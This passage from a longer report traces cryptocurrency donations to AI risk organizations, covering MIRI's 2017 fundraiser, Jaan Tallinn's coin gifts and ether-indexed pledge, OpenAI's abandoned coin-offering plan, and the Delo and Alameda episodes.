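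The middle target can be roughly reconstructed from these figures. The reserves and the Open Philanthropy money would leave about nine months of runway at the start of 2019, so MIRI needed nine months more. At the 2019 budget, that would cost:

$3.5 million × 9/12 = $2.6 million

A third of this is about $875,000, close to the $850,000 that MIRI chose.

Each dollar of a target therefore represented three dollars of expected donations. That is a fair assumption about regular donors, who tend to give again, but a poor one about someone whose coins have just multiplied in price and who may never give again. MIRI therefore left large surprise gifts out of the calculation.

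### Bitcoin in the first two weeks

MIRI passed its first target within two weeks, mostly through bitcoin donations. By 14 December, 137 donors had given $697,638, 76% of it in cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017).

Christian Calderon, whom MIRI described as a cryptocurrency enthusiast, gave more than half of the total, in bitcoin worth $367,575. Bitcoin reached a record price of $19,511 four days after the update, so he must have given at least 18.8 coins. That many coins had been worth about $18,800 on New Year's Day.

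Marius van Voorden, an early bitcoin investor, gave another $59,251. This accounts for most of the undated $71,461 that MIRI credits to him.

Other coin holders had given about $103,000 by then, unless the mid-month total already included some matching money:

$697,638 × 0.76 = $530,000

$530,000 − $367,575 − $59,251 = $103,000

Donors had given only about $167,000 in ordinary money at that point. They gave roughly $684,000 more in the last 17 days of the month, four-fifths of the campaign's total in ordinary money. Tax is probably part of the reason, since Americans had to give by 31 December to claim a deduction for 2017. The campaign therefore depended less on cryptocurrency than its early donations suggested.

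MIRI was one of many charities that benefited from the boom. In 2017, donors gave nearly $70 million in digital currencies through Fidelity Charitable, an American charity that passes donors' money on to causes they choose. That was ten times the 2016 total (Roberts, 2018, *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*).

### The poker players' match

The next large sum in bitcoin came from people known for poker and fantasy sports. On 9 December, according to Card Player, Dan Smith and the brothers Tom and Martin Crowley announced a matching challenge for ten charities. Smith had won just under $20 million in poker tournaments. The Crowleys were by then better known for daily fantasy sports, in which contestants pick a lineup of real athletes and win money if those athletes play well. MIRI nevertheless called all three men professional poker players. Tom Crowley had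 been one before he switched to fantasy sports in 2015, according to RotoGrinders' *$2M DraftKings Fantasy Football World Championship Winner Pledged Half to Charity* (2018).

Dan Smith, Martin Crowley and Tom Crowley had raised money together a year earlier. Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive* (2017) reports that Smith matched $175,000, Martin Crowley gave $525,000 and Tom Crowley added $500,000 once the total had passed $1 million.

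The 2017 challenge was a dollar-for-dollar match:

1. A donor gave to any of the ten charities before noon, Pacific time, on 31 December. They could use the challenge's website or give to MIRI directly and email the receipt.
2. The sponsors gave the same amount to the same charity.
3. Matching stopped when the sponsors' pool ran out. For MIRI it stopped sooner, once the sponsors owed it $300,000.

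A $1,000 gift brought MIRI $2,000 in all until MIRI reached the cap, and $1,000 after that. MIRI recommended that donors give directly, especially if they were American taxpayers or wanted more payment options.

Raising for Effective Giving, the sponsors' partner in the challenge, is a project started in 2014 that raises money from poker players for charities that effective altruists favor. It also administered the next year's match, and MIRI credited it with arranging similar ones in earlier years. Its parent organization, the Effective Altruism Foundation, was a nonprofit active mainly in the German-speaking countries. The foundation's *Annual Review 2017* records that the gambling site PokerStars had also given about $230,000 to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute through the project. AI risk organizations were therefore receiving poker money through the project independently of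 the cryptocurrency boom.

The sponsors began with a matching pool of $1 million and later doubled it. Donors had used up the full $2 million by 28 December, and the poker player Fedor Holz then offered another $250,000. Donations of $2.25 million and an equal match add up to the $4.5 million that MIRI gives as the challenge's total. RotoGrinders reports just over $1.7 million for the 2017 drive, probably confusing it with the previous one.

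MIRI was the only one of the ten charities working on global catastrophic risks. The others worked on global health and poverty, animal welfare or criminal justice. MIRI's donors reached the $300,000 cap within two weeks. Calderon's gift was larger than the cap, so it evidently was not matched in full, if at all. The sponsors paid in bitcoin, which MIRI (2018) valued at $295,899. A 1.4% price change between when the sponsors sent the coins and when they were valued would explain the $4,101 shortfall, and bitcoin's price often moved that much within an hour.

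The match was a real gain for MIRI, partly at the expense of the other nine charities in the challenge. Matching challenges sometimes add less than donors are led to expect, because the sponsors would have given the money anyway. Here the sponsors probably would have given it to someone, but not necessarily to MIRI. The pool ran out, so if MIRI's supporters had not claimed their $300,000, donors to the other nine charities would probably have claimed much of it.

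### Buterin's gift

Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian programmer, was 23 during the campaign. He had co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011 and later invented Ethereum. In June 2014 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a grant of $100,000 over two years that let him work on Ethereum full time (Bitcoin Magazine, 2014). The fellowship came from the foundation of Peter Thiel, who was also one of MIRI's largest donors. Ethereum's network launched in 2015.

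Buterin's gift to MIRI came "toward the very end" of the campaign. It was the third-largest single contribution MIRI had received, after Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million that October and a $1.01 million donation of ether in May.

MIRI valued Buterin's ether donation at $763,970 in its report on the campaign and at $764,970 in its review of the year. One figure is probably a typing error, and the difference doesn't matter for the sums below, which use the first.

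Buterin may well have given exactly 1,000 ether, though MIRI did not publish the number of coins with either value. Both values end in a zero, as any price in dollars and cents does when multiplied by 1,000. For 1,000 ether, one of them would mean a price of $763.97, close to the $794.64 at which ether traded on 18 December. This is only a guess, since one amount in ten ends in a zero by chance.

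If the figure is right, the coins were worth $8,170 at the start of 2017, $1.27 million on 12 January 2018 and $85,260 in December 2018.

Without Buterin's gift, MIRI's campaign would have raised $1,740,655, which was still enough to meet its targets. MIRI announced on 27 December that it had passed the third target.

### How much of the money came in coins

MIRI put the cryptocurrency share of the whole campaign at 66%, mainly in bitcoin and ether. That is about $1.65 million:

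$2,504,625 × 0.66 = $1,653,000

The named gifts make up most of it.

| Coin gift | Coin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 |
| Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | Bitcoin | $295,899 |
| Marius van Voorden | Bitcoin | $59,251 |
| Named gifts together | | $1,486,695 |
| Other coin donors | | about $166,000 |
| All coin gifts | | about $1,653,000 |

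MIRI rounded the share to a whole percent, so the true total could be between $1.64 million and $1.67 million, and the other cryptocurrency donors could have given between $154,000 and $179,000.

The 66% measures how donors paid, which can differ from where their wealth came from. The sponsors of the match had offered a fixed number of dollars and happened to pay in bitcoin. Excluding their $295,899 from the coin gifts leaves about $1.36 million, or 54% of the campaign. The 66% also leaves out an unknown amount of cryptocurrency wealth, because a donor who sold bitcoin at a profit and sent MIRI a check counts as a cash donor. Some of the 42 people who gave between $5,000 and $50,000, for a total of $631,595, may have done this, although the tax rules gave Americans a good reason to donate the coins directly.

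A better estimate of the share from cryptocurrency wealth is therefore a little over half, rather than two-thirds, and nearly all of that came from Buterin and Calderon.

### The campaign without the coins

The table removes the coin gifts step by step and assumes that everyone else would have given the same amount.

| Gifts removed | Campaign total | Targets met |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,504,625 | All three |
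| Buterin's | $1,740,655 | All three |
| Buterin's, Calderon's and van Voorden's | $1,313,829 | All three |
| All coin gifts except the poker players' match | about $1,147,000 | $625,000 and $850,000 |
| All coin gifts | about $852,000 | $625,000 and perhaps $850,000 |

Without the cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI would have comfortably met its first target and missed its third by about $400,000. It is unclear whether it would have met the second, $850,000. If cryptocurrency made up exactly 66% of the total, the other gifts exceeded that target by less than $2,000, but because the percentage is rounded, they could have been as low as $839,000 or as high as $864,000.

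The last row is too pessimistic, and the row above it, at about $1,147,000, is more realistic. The sponsors had publicly promised a match in dollars and would presumably have kept that promise even if they had owned no bitcoin. Cash donors gave far more than $300,000, so they could have claimed the whole match by themselves.

Even that is probably too low, because some of the smaller coin donors would otherwise have given cash. A regular supporter whose bitcoin has risen twentyfold saves tax by giving coins instead of cash, so a coin gift may replace the usual cash one. If the donors of the last $166,000 had instead given 62 cents in cash for each dollar they gave in coins, MIRI would have reached its third target as well. This argument is much weaker for Buterin, whose fortune came from ether, and probably for Calderon.

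Some cash donors would probably have given more in a slower campaign. MIRI had told its long-time supporters that its stronger reserves might make this a better year than usual to fund other projects, and people who saw the running total on the campaign page pass target after target had good reason to give elsewhere.

Without any cryptocurrency wealth, MIRI would probably still have met its second target, which would have put it on track to fund its full two-year plan. But meeting that target would have covered the plan only if donors gave a further twice that amount before 2019, for an expected total of $2.55 million. MIRI raised nearly that much in December alone. The cryptocurrency gifts let it start hiring without relying on its forecast of 2018 donations. Its next campaign, in 2018, raised well under half as much as the December 2017 fundraiser.

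### Buterin's later gifts

In May 2021 MIRI put Buterin's previous donations at over $1 million, so he must have given it at least $235,000 besides the December ether. That month he gave it another 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. He also gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which the institute's spokesperson valued at $665.8 million, according to Bordelon (2024), *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. The tokens probably fetched no more than about $550 million, since InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists the institute's entire revenue for 2021 as $549,531,672.

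## Jaan Tallinn's giving from bitcoin and ether holdings

Jaan Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype, and he was giving money to MIRI before Ethereum's network existed. He belongs among the cryptocurrency donors because of his later holdings. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that most of his personal wealth was in cryptocurrency by November 2020.

Two of Tallinn's gifts before 2021, both to the London company Faculty AI, are recorded as made in cryptocurrency. Together they were worth about $750,000. He gave several million dollars more through two grantmaking organizations, and in 2020 he pledged annual donations with a minimum tied to the price of ether.

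### How a Skype founder came to hold coins

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005. He invested in startups, including the AI company DeepMind, and co-founded two AI risk organizations, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University.

The date Tallinn moved into coins is less certain. Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried's empire* (2022) reports that he had lent $110 million worth of ether to the trading firm Alameda Research by March 2018, so he owned a great deal of it by then. He could have bought it at any time from the 2014 sale onward.

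Tallinn may never have decided to put most of his wealth into cryptocurrency. Between the start of 2017 and 12 January 2018, the price of ether rose by a factor of 156. Someone who began with 1% of their wealth in ether, and whose other assets kept the same value, would have ended with 61% in ether without buying any more. Tallinn's portfolio surely looked different, but his remarks fit this pattern. In *Interview with Jaan Tallinn* (2021), published by EstBAN, a network of Estonian startup investors, he named cryptocurrency companies as the leading performers among his investments.

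Tallinn also saw value in the technology itself. He told EstBAN that blockchains offer a neutral platform for maintaining data, on which people could build prediction systems that might make political decisions more rational. He had made a similar point at an effective altruism conference, in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, saying that people who don't trust each other can use a blockchain to agree on data without a central authority. He wondered whether this could help countries or companies coordinate.

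Tallinn may have come to Ethereum through the Thiel Fellowship, whose members he got to know while looking for startups to back. Buterin won a fellowship in 2014. This is only a guess, as Tallinn did not mention Ethereum when he described the fellowship network.

### The gifts to Faculty AI

Faculty AI builds machine learning systems for companies and governments. Tallinn gave it 350 ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000 at the time, and 50 bitcoin in March 2020, worth about $316,000. These figures are unusually good evidence because they come from accounts the company filed with the British business registry and include the number of coins. MIRI, by contrast, published only dollar values for McCaleb's XRP and Buterin's 2017 ether.

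The valuations imply prices of $1,240 per ether and $6,320 per bitcoin, so Tallinn gave the ether very near its peak and probably gave the bitcoin just after the coronavirus crash of 12 March.

Faculty was an unusual recipient for Tallinn because it was a business. In 2018 he said that he supported almost entirely nonprofits, because an organization that pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other. His investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty, but he donated the coins to pay for safety research and got no new shares in return. If the gift made the company more valuable, other shareholders got over 90% of the benefit.

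The research also dealt mainly with the faults of existing AI systems, such as bias, opacity and poor protection of private data. Tallinn justified funding it by arguing that methods for understanding today's systems might also reveal the intentions of a system smarter than people. That is plausible for work on explaining how a model reaches its decisions, some of which Faculty did, but less convincing for work on bias. Tallinn had said in 2018 that work on short-term problems would not obviously carry over to superhuman systems, though some of it might.

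Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Kahn that the donation had helped the company hire several AI safety experts. Faculty is at best a borderline case, though, under this report's definition of an AI risk organization.

Tallinn said he gave coins to avoid capital gains tax, as American donors do. If he had sold the ether first, a 20% tax could have reduced Faculty's $434,000 by as much as $87,000. He could not claim a charitable deduction, though, because Faculty was not a charity.

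### What the coins did to Faculty's books

Faculty's accountants didn't know how to record the gift of cryptocurrency and had to find someone who did. They decided to treat the coins as an intangible asset, like a patent or software license. This was the usual approach in 2020, but some experts thought companies should account for coins as financial instruments.

The category has three consequences:

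1. The company amortizes the asset, which means that it lowers the recorded value a little each year, as if the coins were wearing out.
2. If the market price falls well below the recorded value, the company writes the asset down and reports the difference as a loss, called an impairment charge.
3. If the price rises above what the company recorded at the start, the books don't show the gain.

This makes some sense for a patent, which expires and has no daily market price, but less for a bitcoin, which doesn't expire and has a public price. The table shows how far the market value of Tallinn's coins moved, assuming Faculty kept them all. The prices are the CoinMarketCap and Kaiko figures given earlier, except for ether at the end of 2020. Ether's lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, in the first days of January, so it must have been worth slightly more than that at New Year.

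| Date | 350 ether | 50 bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the gift | $434,000 | $316,000 |
| 16 December 2018 | $29,841 | not yet given |
| 30 March 2020 | $46,515 | $321,492 |
| End of December 2020 | slightly over $250,000 | over $1.4 million |

At the end of 2020, the ether was still worth about 40% less than on the day of the gift. The bitcoin more than quadrupled in value in nine months, but Faculty could record it at no more than about $316,000 until it sold the coins, so its accounts left out more than $1 million of their value.

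Faculty did sell some ether. Kahn puts the sales at about $144,000 between March 2019 and March 2020, but this is hard to reconcile with the market. Even if Faculty had sold all 350 coins, it would have needed an average price of $411 to raise that much:

$144,000 ÷ 350 = $411

Ether peaked at about $360 in that period. The likeliest explanation is that $144,000 was the original recorded value of the coins that Faculty sold, not the cash it received. At $1,240 each, that would be about 116 ether, a third of the gift, and they could have brought in at most about $42,000. (Faculty might instead have had ether from somewhere else, but no other source is known.)

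If that is right, Faculty raised very little cash from the first gift in its first two years, so other income must have paid for most of the safety work in that time. A company with government contracts could wait for the money, which a small charity might not have been able to do.

### From BERI to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Most of Tallinn's giving went through intermediaries. In 2017 he decided to give much more than before. He explained the following year, half-jokingly, that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money stopped meaning anything. That is a reason to give sooner, but it doesn't explain why he decided to increase his giving in 2017. The rise in ether's price that year may have contributed, though he didn't mention it.

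To give more, Tallinn needed help choosing recipients, so he approached the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch had founded in 2017 to help institutions. Critch joked that Tallinn qualified as one. BERI supports university groups that work on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

Tallinn said in 2018 that he couldn't easily give BERI more, because his share of its funding would become too large. He was probably thinking of the US rule that a public charity must generally have broad support rather than depend on one rich donor. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts his total funding for BERI at more than $7 million by July 2022, but doesn't give a separate figure for the years before 2021.

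In 2019 BERI decided to hand its grantmaking for Tallinn over to others. It gave about $2 million, which had come from him, to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. The SFF keeps some money in a donor-advised fund, but it mainly runs a process that helps wealthy donors decide where to give.

That process, called the S-process, works roughly as follows:

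1. Organizations apply, and a changing group of assessors studies the applications.
2. Each assessor estimates how much good additional money would do at each organization. The first $100,000 may be far more useful than the fifth.
3. Each donor decides how much to rely on each assessor.
4. A spreadsheet combines these judgments into a proposed set of grants for each donor, who can adjust the amounts before committing.

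Two donors can use the same assessors and still make different grants. In the second half of 2020, Tallinn was due to give $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, while McCaleb, who had joined as a second donor, gave it nothing.

The table adds up the grants that the SFF recommended before 2021, by source of money.

| Round | SFF's own fund | Tallinn | McCaleb |
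|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | $880,000 | none | none |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | $920,000 | none | none |
| First half of 2020 | $650,000 | $920,000 | $250,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $432,000 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | $2,882,000 | $3,625,000 | $500,000 |

Another grant, of $218,000, came from a different source. The amounts may slightly exceed what recipients received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warned that some grants might not be made if they were too difficult to arrange, and two small grants from that round are still listed without a receiving charity.

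The SFF recommended about $880,000 more in grants from its own fund than the $2 million the fund started with from BERI, so someone must have added money, most likely Tallinn. Adding BERI's $2 million to the grants in the table would count it twice, because the SFF used that money to make them.

Under the new arrangement, Tallinn's share of the two 2020 rounds included $823,000 for MIRI, over eight times what he gave it in the year of McCaleb's first XRP gift. Not all of the money went to AI risk organizations, since the SFF's own fund also supported a longevity institute, a group working on new cities and a meditation project.

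The field was small, and donors, organizers and recipients overlapped. Critch had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley training nonprofit that received several grants, and he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, was set to receive $630,000 from him and the SFF's fund over the four rounds. Outside assessors reduce the risk of favoritism, but the donors still choose which assessors to rely on.

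Grants through the SFF probably account for nearly all of the roughly $143,000 that MIRI credits to McCaleb beyond his two XRP gifts. He gave MIRI $40,000 through the SFF in 2020, and another $102,000 in 2020 and 2021 to AI Impacts, a research group whose grants MIRI received on its behalf. These grants total $142,000, so matching funds are not needed to explain the amount.

### Which gifts were coins

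Only the two Faculty gifts are documented as transfers of coins. The SFF's grants and BERI's total are listed in dollars. Tallinn could have sent coins to the donor-advised fund, sold coins and sent the proceeds, or used other money.

The tax reason Tallinn gave for the Faculty gifts would also apply to many of these donations, so at least some were probably made in cryptocurrency. But this is an inference from his habits, and the amount could be anywhere from nothing to several million dollars.

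The case that Tallinn's giving came from cryptocurrency wealth is stronger for his later gifts. By 2020 most of his fortune was in coins, so he could afford the $3.6 million he committed through the SFF that year largely because coins had risen in value, even if he paid in dollars. His $100,000 for MIRI in 2013 or early 2014 more likely came from Skype and his early investments. For the years in between, there's no good way to tell how much of his giving came from each source.

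### A pledge measured in ether

In 2020, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn pledged that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would make endpoint grants worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. An endpoint grant is his term for money that reaches an organization that will spend it rather than pass it on. Without this condition, he could have met the pledge by moving money into a fund and leaving it there.

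The pledge set the size of his giving but not the form. He could pay in ether, bitcoin or dollars.

| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $100 | about $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $881.96 | $17.6 million | over $11 million through the SFF alone |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
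| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* puts his giving that year at about twice his minimum. The minimum and the ether price for 2020 were calculated backward from that statement. The 2023 figures come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*.

The 2022 row is an estimate. Its commitment uses the year's lowest trading price, and its result includes only some of the grants that the SFF recommended for Tallinn in that year's rounds. His giving in the other four years came to about $121 million, more than the roughly $100 million that the formula required over all five, so the 2022 row isn't evidence that he fell short.

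Tallinn's 2021 total included $1.9 million for organizations that make grants themselves. He noted that some of this probably shouldn't count toward the minimum, but he would still be well above it if all $1.9 million were excluded.

### What the lowest price does for the donor

The formula protects Tallinn from having to sell more coins than he planned. Whenever he sells during the year, the price is at least as high as the year's lowest, so 20,000 ether will always cover the minimum:

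coins needed = 20,000 × lowest price ÷ price when he sells

Tallinn needs to sell all 20,000 ether to meet his minimum for the year only if he sells at the year's lowest price. At about $4,170, the price MIRI gave for Buterin's ether in May 2021, he could have covered that year's minimum with about 3,440 coins.

A pledge based on the price on 1 January would have been much riskier for Tallinn. Ether began 2022 at about $3,700, so pledging the value of 20,000 ether would have committed him to giving $74 million. At that year's lowest price, he would have had to sell about 84,000 ether to raise that much. He might have had to choose between breaking the pledge and selling a large part of his holdings after the price had crashed.

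Tallinn linked his minimum giving to ether, which committed him to giving more as he got richer. Recipients would probably have received less under a simpler pledge of a fixed dollar amount. If he had promised $2 million a year, roughly what the formula required in 2020, his minimum for the five years would have been $10 million instead of about $100 million.

The formula required little of Tallinn in its first year, though. The March crash set his minimum donation for 2020 at about $2 million, but by December 31, 20,000 ether were worth over $14 million. He gave $4.3 million, which was double the minimum but only about 30% of the coins' year-end value. Kahn cites a 2019 estimate that put Tallinn's net worth at $900 million, so the minimum was about 0.2% of his wealth.

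### What it leaves uncertain for recipients

The pledge's weakness for recipients is that the minimum can only fall as the year goes on. In January they can calculate the most the pledge could require by multiplying the current price by 20,000, but they can't calculate the least, because even a brief price drop in December could lower the amount. In 2022 the minimum fell from $74 million in January to $17.6 million by the summer.

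Planning further ahead was even harder. The pledged minimum for 2024 turned out to be about 20 times the minimum for 2020, which nobody could have planned for. Tallinn also pledged only a total for his giving, with no commitment to any single organization. An organization that wanted to hire someone for three years had to win one grant and then hope to win another.

The uncertainty also affected Tallinn's own planning. In April 2022 he expected that, if ether held its price, he would have to give away more than the S-process could handle. Ether fell below $1,000 within two months.

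## OpenAI, Ben Delo and Alameda Research

Tallinn and McCaleb gave to both OpenAI and MIRI, and two other cryptocurrency fortunes were connected to the field before 2021. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the trading platform BitMEX, agreed to supply about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy's grants, but none of it arrived. Alameda Research, a trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2017, gave money to both MIRI and OpenAI. Delo and Bankman-Fried later faced criminal charges over their businesses, so the organizations that dealt with them faced a risk largely unrelated to cryptocurrency prices.

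### McCaleb and OpenAI's search for donors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Unlike MIRI, OpenAI set out to build such AI, so it is an AI risk organization only in a loose sense.

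OpenAI also needed far more money. It announced at its launch that donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2025) told a court that it received about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 through 2020. Musk supplied much of the early money. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a message in which his money manager put his donations at $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI, Musk told the manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly $5 million. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, a report from the later trial between Musk and OpenAI, quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash."

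McCaleb helped fill the gap. On 20 February 2018, OpenAI (2018) named him and Tallinn as new donors, along with Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve, and three others. Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff the same day.

It is uncertain how much McCaleb gave and whether he gave XRP, another coin or dollars. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, including $20,008,279 from Newell, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*. If McCaleb gave that year, his gift was therefore under $30 million. It was probably far less, because money also came from foundations tied to the billionaires Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, from Amazon's cloud computing business and from Alameda.

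McCaleb is not among the major donors named in the trial report. He may have given a smaller sum or used an intermediary. One of the major donors was Fidelity Charitable, which had handled many coin gifts during the boom. An XRP holder could have donated coins there and recommended a grant to OpenAI, which would then have received ordinary money. But Musk's foundation had also applied for a charitable account at Fidelity, so the donation could just as well have come from Musk.

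### The coin that OpenAI almost sold

The new donors could not give as much as OpenAI's leaders expected to need. In notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018. The leaders thought they would eventually have to raise $10 billion, and Musk told them that nobody would donate that much.

They then considered an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organization creates a new digital coin and sells it to the public to raise money, much as the Ethereum project did in 2014. Altman proposed the sale in January 2018, according to *Musk's amended lawsuit against OpenAI names Microsoft as defendant*, a news story about Musk's complaint. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also links the idea to Altman.

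OpenAI's account is compatible with this. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January to an ICO that would raise $10 billion and involve a for-profit subsidiary, and he told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. That was about 75 times the contributions OpenAI received over five years. The sum probably seemed less outlandish that month than it would have at almost any other time, because XRP and ether had just peaked.

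The plan lasted about two weeks. On 21 January Altman warned Musk by email that members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about the ICO, including its possible unintended effects. On 31 January Musk replied by email that he would not support the ICO because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with the ICO." OpenAI (2024) later published this email, which also became an exhibit at the trial. He thought the ICO seemed too good to be true. He wanted either for OpenAI to seek much larger donations and more credible board members, or to expand AI work at his car company, Tesla.

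Brockman replied that evening that Musk's decision matched how OpenAI's thinking had changed. He reported that people he had talked to were willing to donate but much keener to invest. Altman was already working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

The effect of Musk's refusal is hard to judge. Brockman had reason to please OpenAI's most important donor, so his reply alone is weak evidence that the others had already changed their minds. Altman's email is better evidence, because he passed on the staff's objections ten days before Musk refused. Most likely, OpenAI's leaders had serious doubts by late January and Musk's email ended the discussion.

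The claim that Musk first agreed to the sale is less well supported. It comes from OpenAI, which was defending itself against his lawsuit, and his email shows only that he had considered the idea. The trial did not settle the point. Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found Musk had sued too late.

### Why selling a coin is riskier than receiving one

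An ICO and a gift of XRP both bring in money from cryptocurrency, but they put the organization in very different positions.

| | Gift of an existing coin | Sale of a new coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the coins | The donor | The organization |
| What supports the price | An existing market | Buyers' hopes for the organization |
| What the other side gets | At most a tax benefit | A coin that may gain or lose value |
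| Who loses if the price then falls | The charity, until it sells | The buyers |

Musk's worry about credibility looks well founded. If OpenAI had sold $10 billion of coins on 12 January 2018 and their price had then followed ether's, the coins would have been worth about $670 million by mid-December. OpenAI could have kept the $10 billion, but many people would have lost most of what they had paid to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity.

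Regulators were another danger. The US securities regulator sued Ripple over XRP in December 2020 because Ripple had sold the coin, and it had no similar reason to pursue a charity that had only accepted some. MIRI's conduct was closer to Ripple's in January 2014, when MIRI offered its XRP to supporters, but it was reselling a coin that other people had created.

The ICO might have made its buyers rich if the coin had been tied to OpenAI's success, since OpenAI valued its nonprofit's stake in the company at about $130 billion in January 2026. But such a coin would have needed some claim on OpenAI's income. That would have made it much like a company share, and selling it to the public would have raised the same legal questions.

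OpenAI turned to a small number of investors instead. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit, that limited how much investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. A draft of the terms from August 2018 had warned investors that they could lose their money and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft's lawyers could weigh that warning properly, which many people buying a new coin at the height of a boom would not have done.

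### Ben Delo's promised millions

Delo's fortune came from BitMEX, which lets people trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In May 2019, at 35, he signed the Giving Pledge, promising to give more than half of his wealth to charity during his life or in his will (The Block, *BitMEX co-founder signs the Giving Pledge*, 2019). The pledge is a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

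May (2019), in *Britain's youngest self-made billionaire joins the Giving Pledge*, reported that Delo was the first person to devote his Giving Pledge entirely to humanity's long-term future. Delo took the idea from effective altruism and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement. The threats he listed included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced AI, so AI risk organizations could expect only part of the money.

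Delo's first contact in effective altruism was Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit, since renamed Longview Philanthropy, that advises large donors. *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) credits Effective Giving with helping him settle on the long-term future as his top priority. Effective Giving also looked for places where he could give and started the talks that led to his partnership with Open Philanthropy.

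Open Philanthropy announced the partnership in November 2019. It worked much like a fund with a single manager:

1. Delo would supply money, at first about $5 million a year.
2. Open Philanthropy would choose the grants, judging each one by how well it improved civilization's long-term prospects.
3. Recipients would apply to and report to Open Philanthropy as usual.

The $5 million was four times the annual amount Open Philanthropy had committed to MIRI in 2017. The announcement gave three examples of intended grants. Two were for organizations that worked on AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

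In October 2020 US prosecutors charged Delo and his BitMEX co-founders with failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. Delo pleaded guilty in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with Delo after the charges but before his plea, and later added a note to its announcement saying that it had never received any money from him.

By then Open Philanthropy had told a few grantees that Delo was paying for part of their grants. Its main funders, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, covered the full amount, so those grantees lost nothing. They were protected because their contract was with a funder that had other money. A small charity that had hired staff based on a direct promise from Delo would have had to find the salaries elsewhere during the pandemic.

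If the charges had come after Open Philanthropy spent $5 million of Delo's money, it would have had to choose between defending the gift and finding $5 million to return. Reasonable people could have disagreed about which was right. Delo's offense was failing to screen BitMEX's customers properly, which did not mean the money belonged to someone else. The pardon removed the legal penalties, but it came more than four years after the grants the money was meant to support.

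Delo may have supported AI risk work by other routes. In June 2019, five months before the partnership, Gunther (2019) reported in *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist* that Delo was already supporting "efforts to manage artificial intelligence." The recipients and amounts are uncertain.

### Alameda Research and the $110 million loan

Delo looked for causes to support after making his fortune, but Alameda was founded to fund them. According to Semafor, the idea for the firm came out of conversations among effective altruists about the quickest way to raise money for their movement. Tara Mac Aulay, who was already trading cryptocurrency on her own, founded it with Bankman-Fried and a handful of others. *The Effective Altruism movement was warned about SBF in 2018* (Lopatto, 2022) describes Alameda as a firm that effective altruists funded and staffed to earn money for their causes.

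Investors outside the movement did not take the founders seriously, so the founders borrowed from people within it. Luke Ding, a currency trader turned philanthropist, lent $6 million in January 2018. Tallinn lent ether worth $110 million, which would have been about 86,000 coins at the 12 January 2018 price. His loan was worth more than ten times what AI Impacts had forecast the whole AI safety field would spend in 2017.

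The loans charged 43% interest. If that was a yearly rate, Alameda owed Tallinn about $3.9 million for each month it kept the full amount:

$110 million × 0.43 ÷ 12 = $3.9 million

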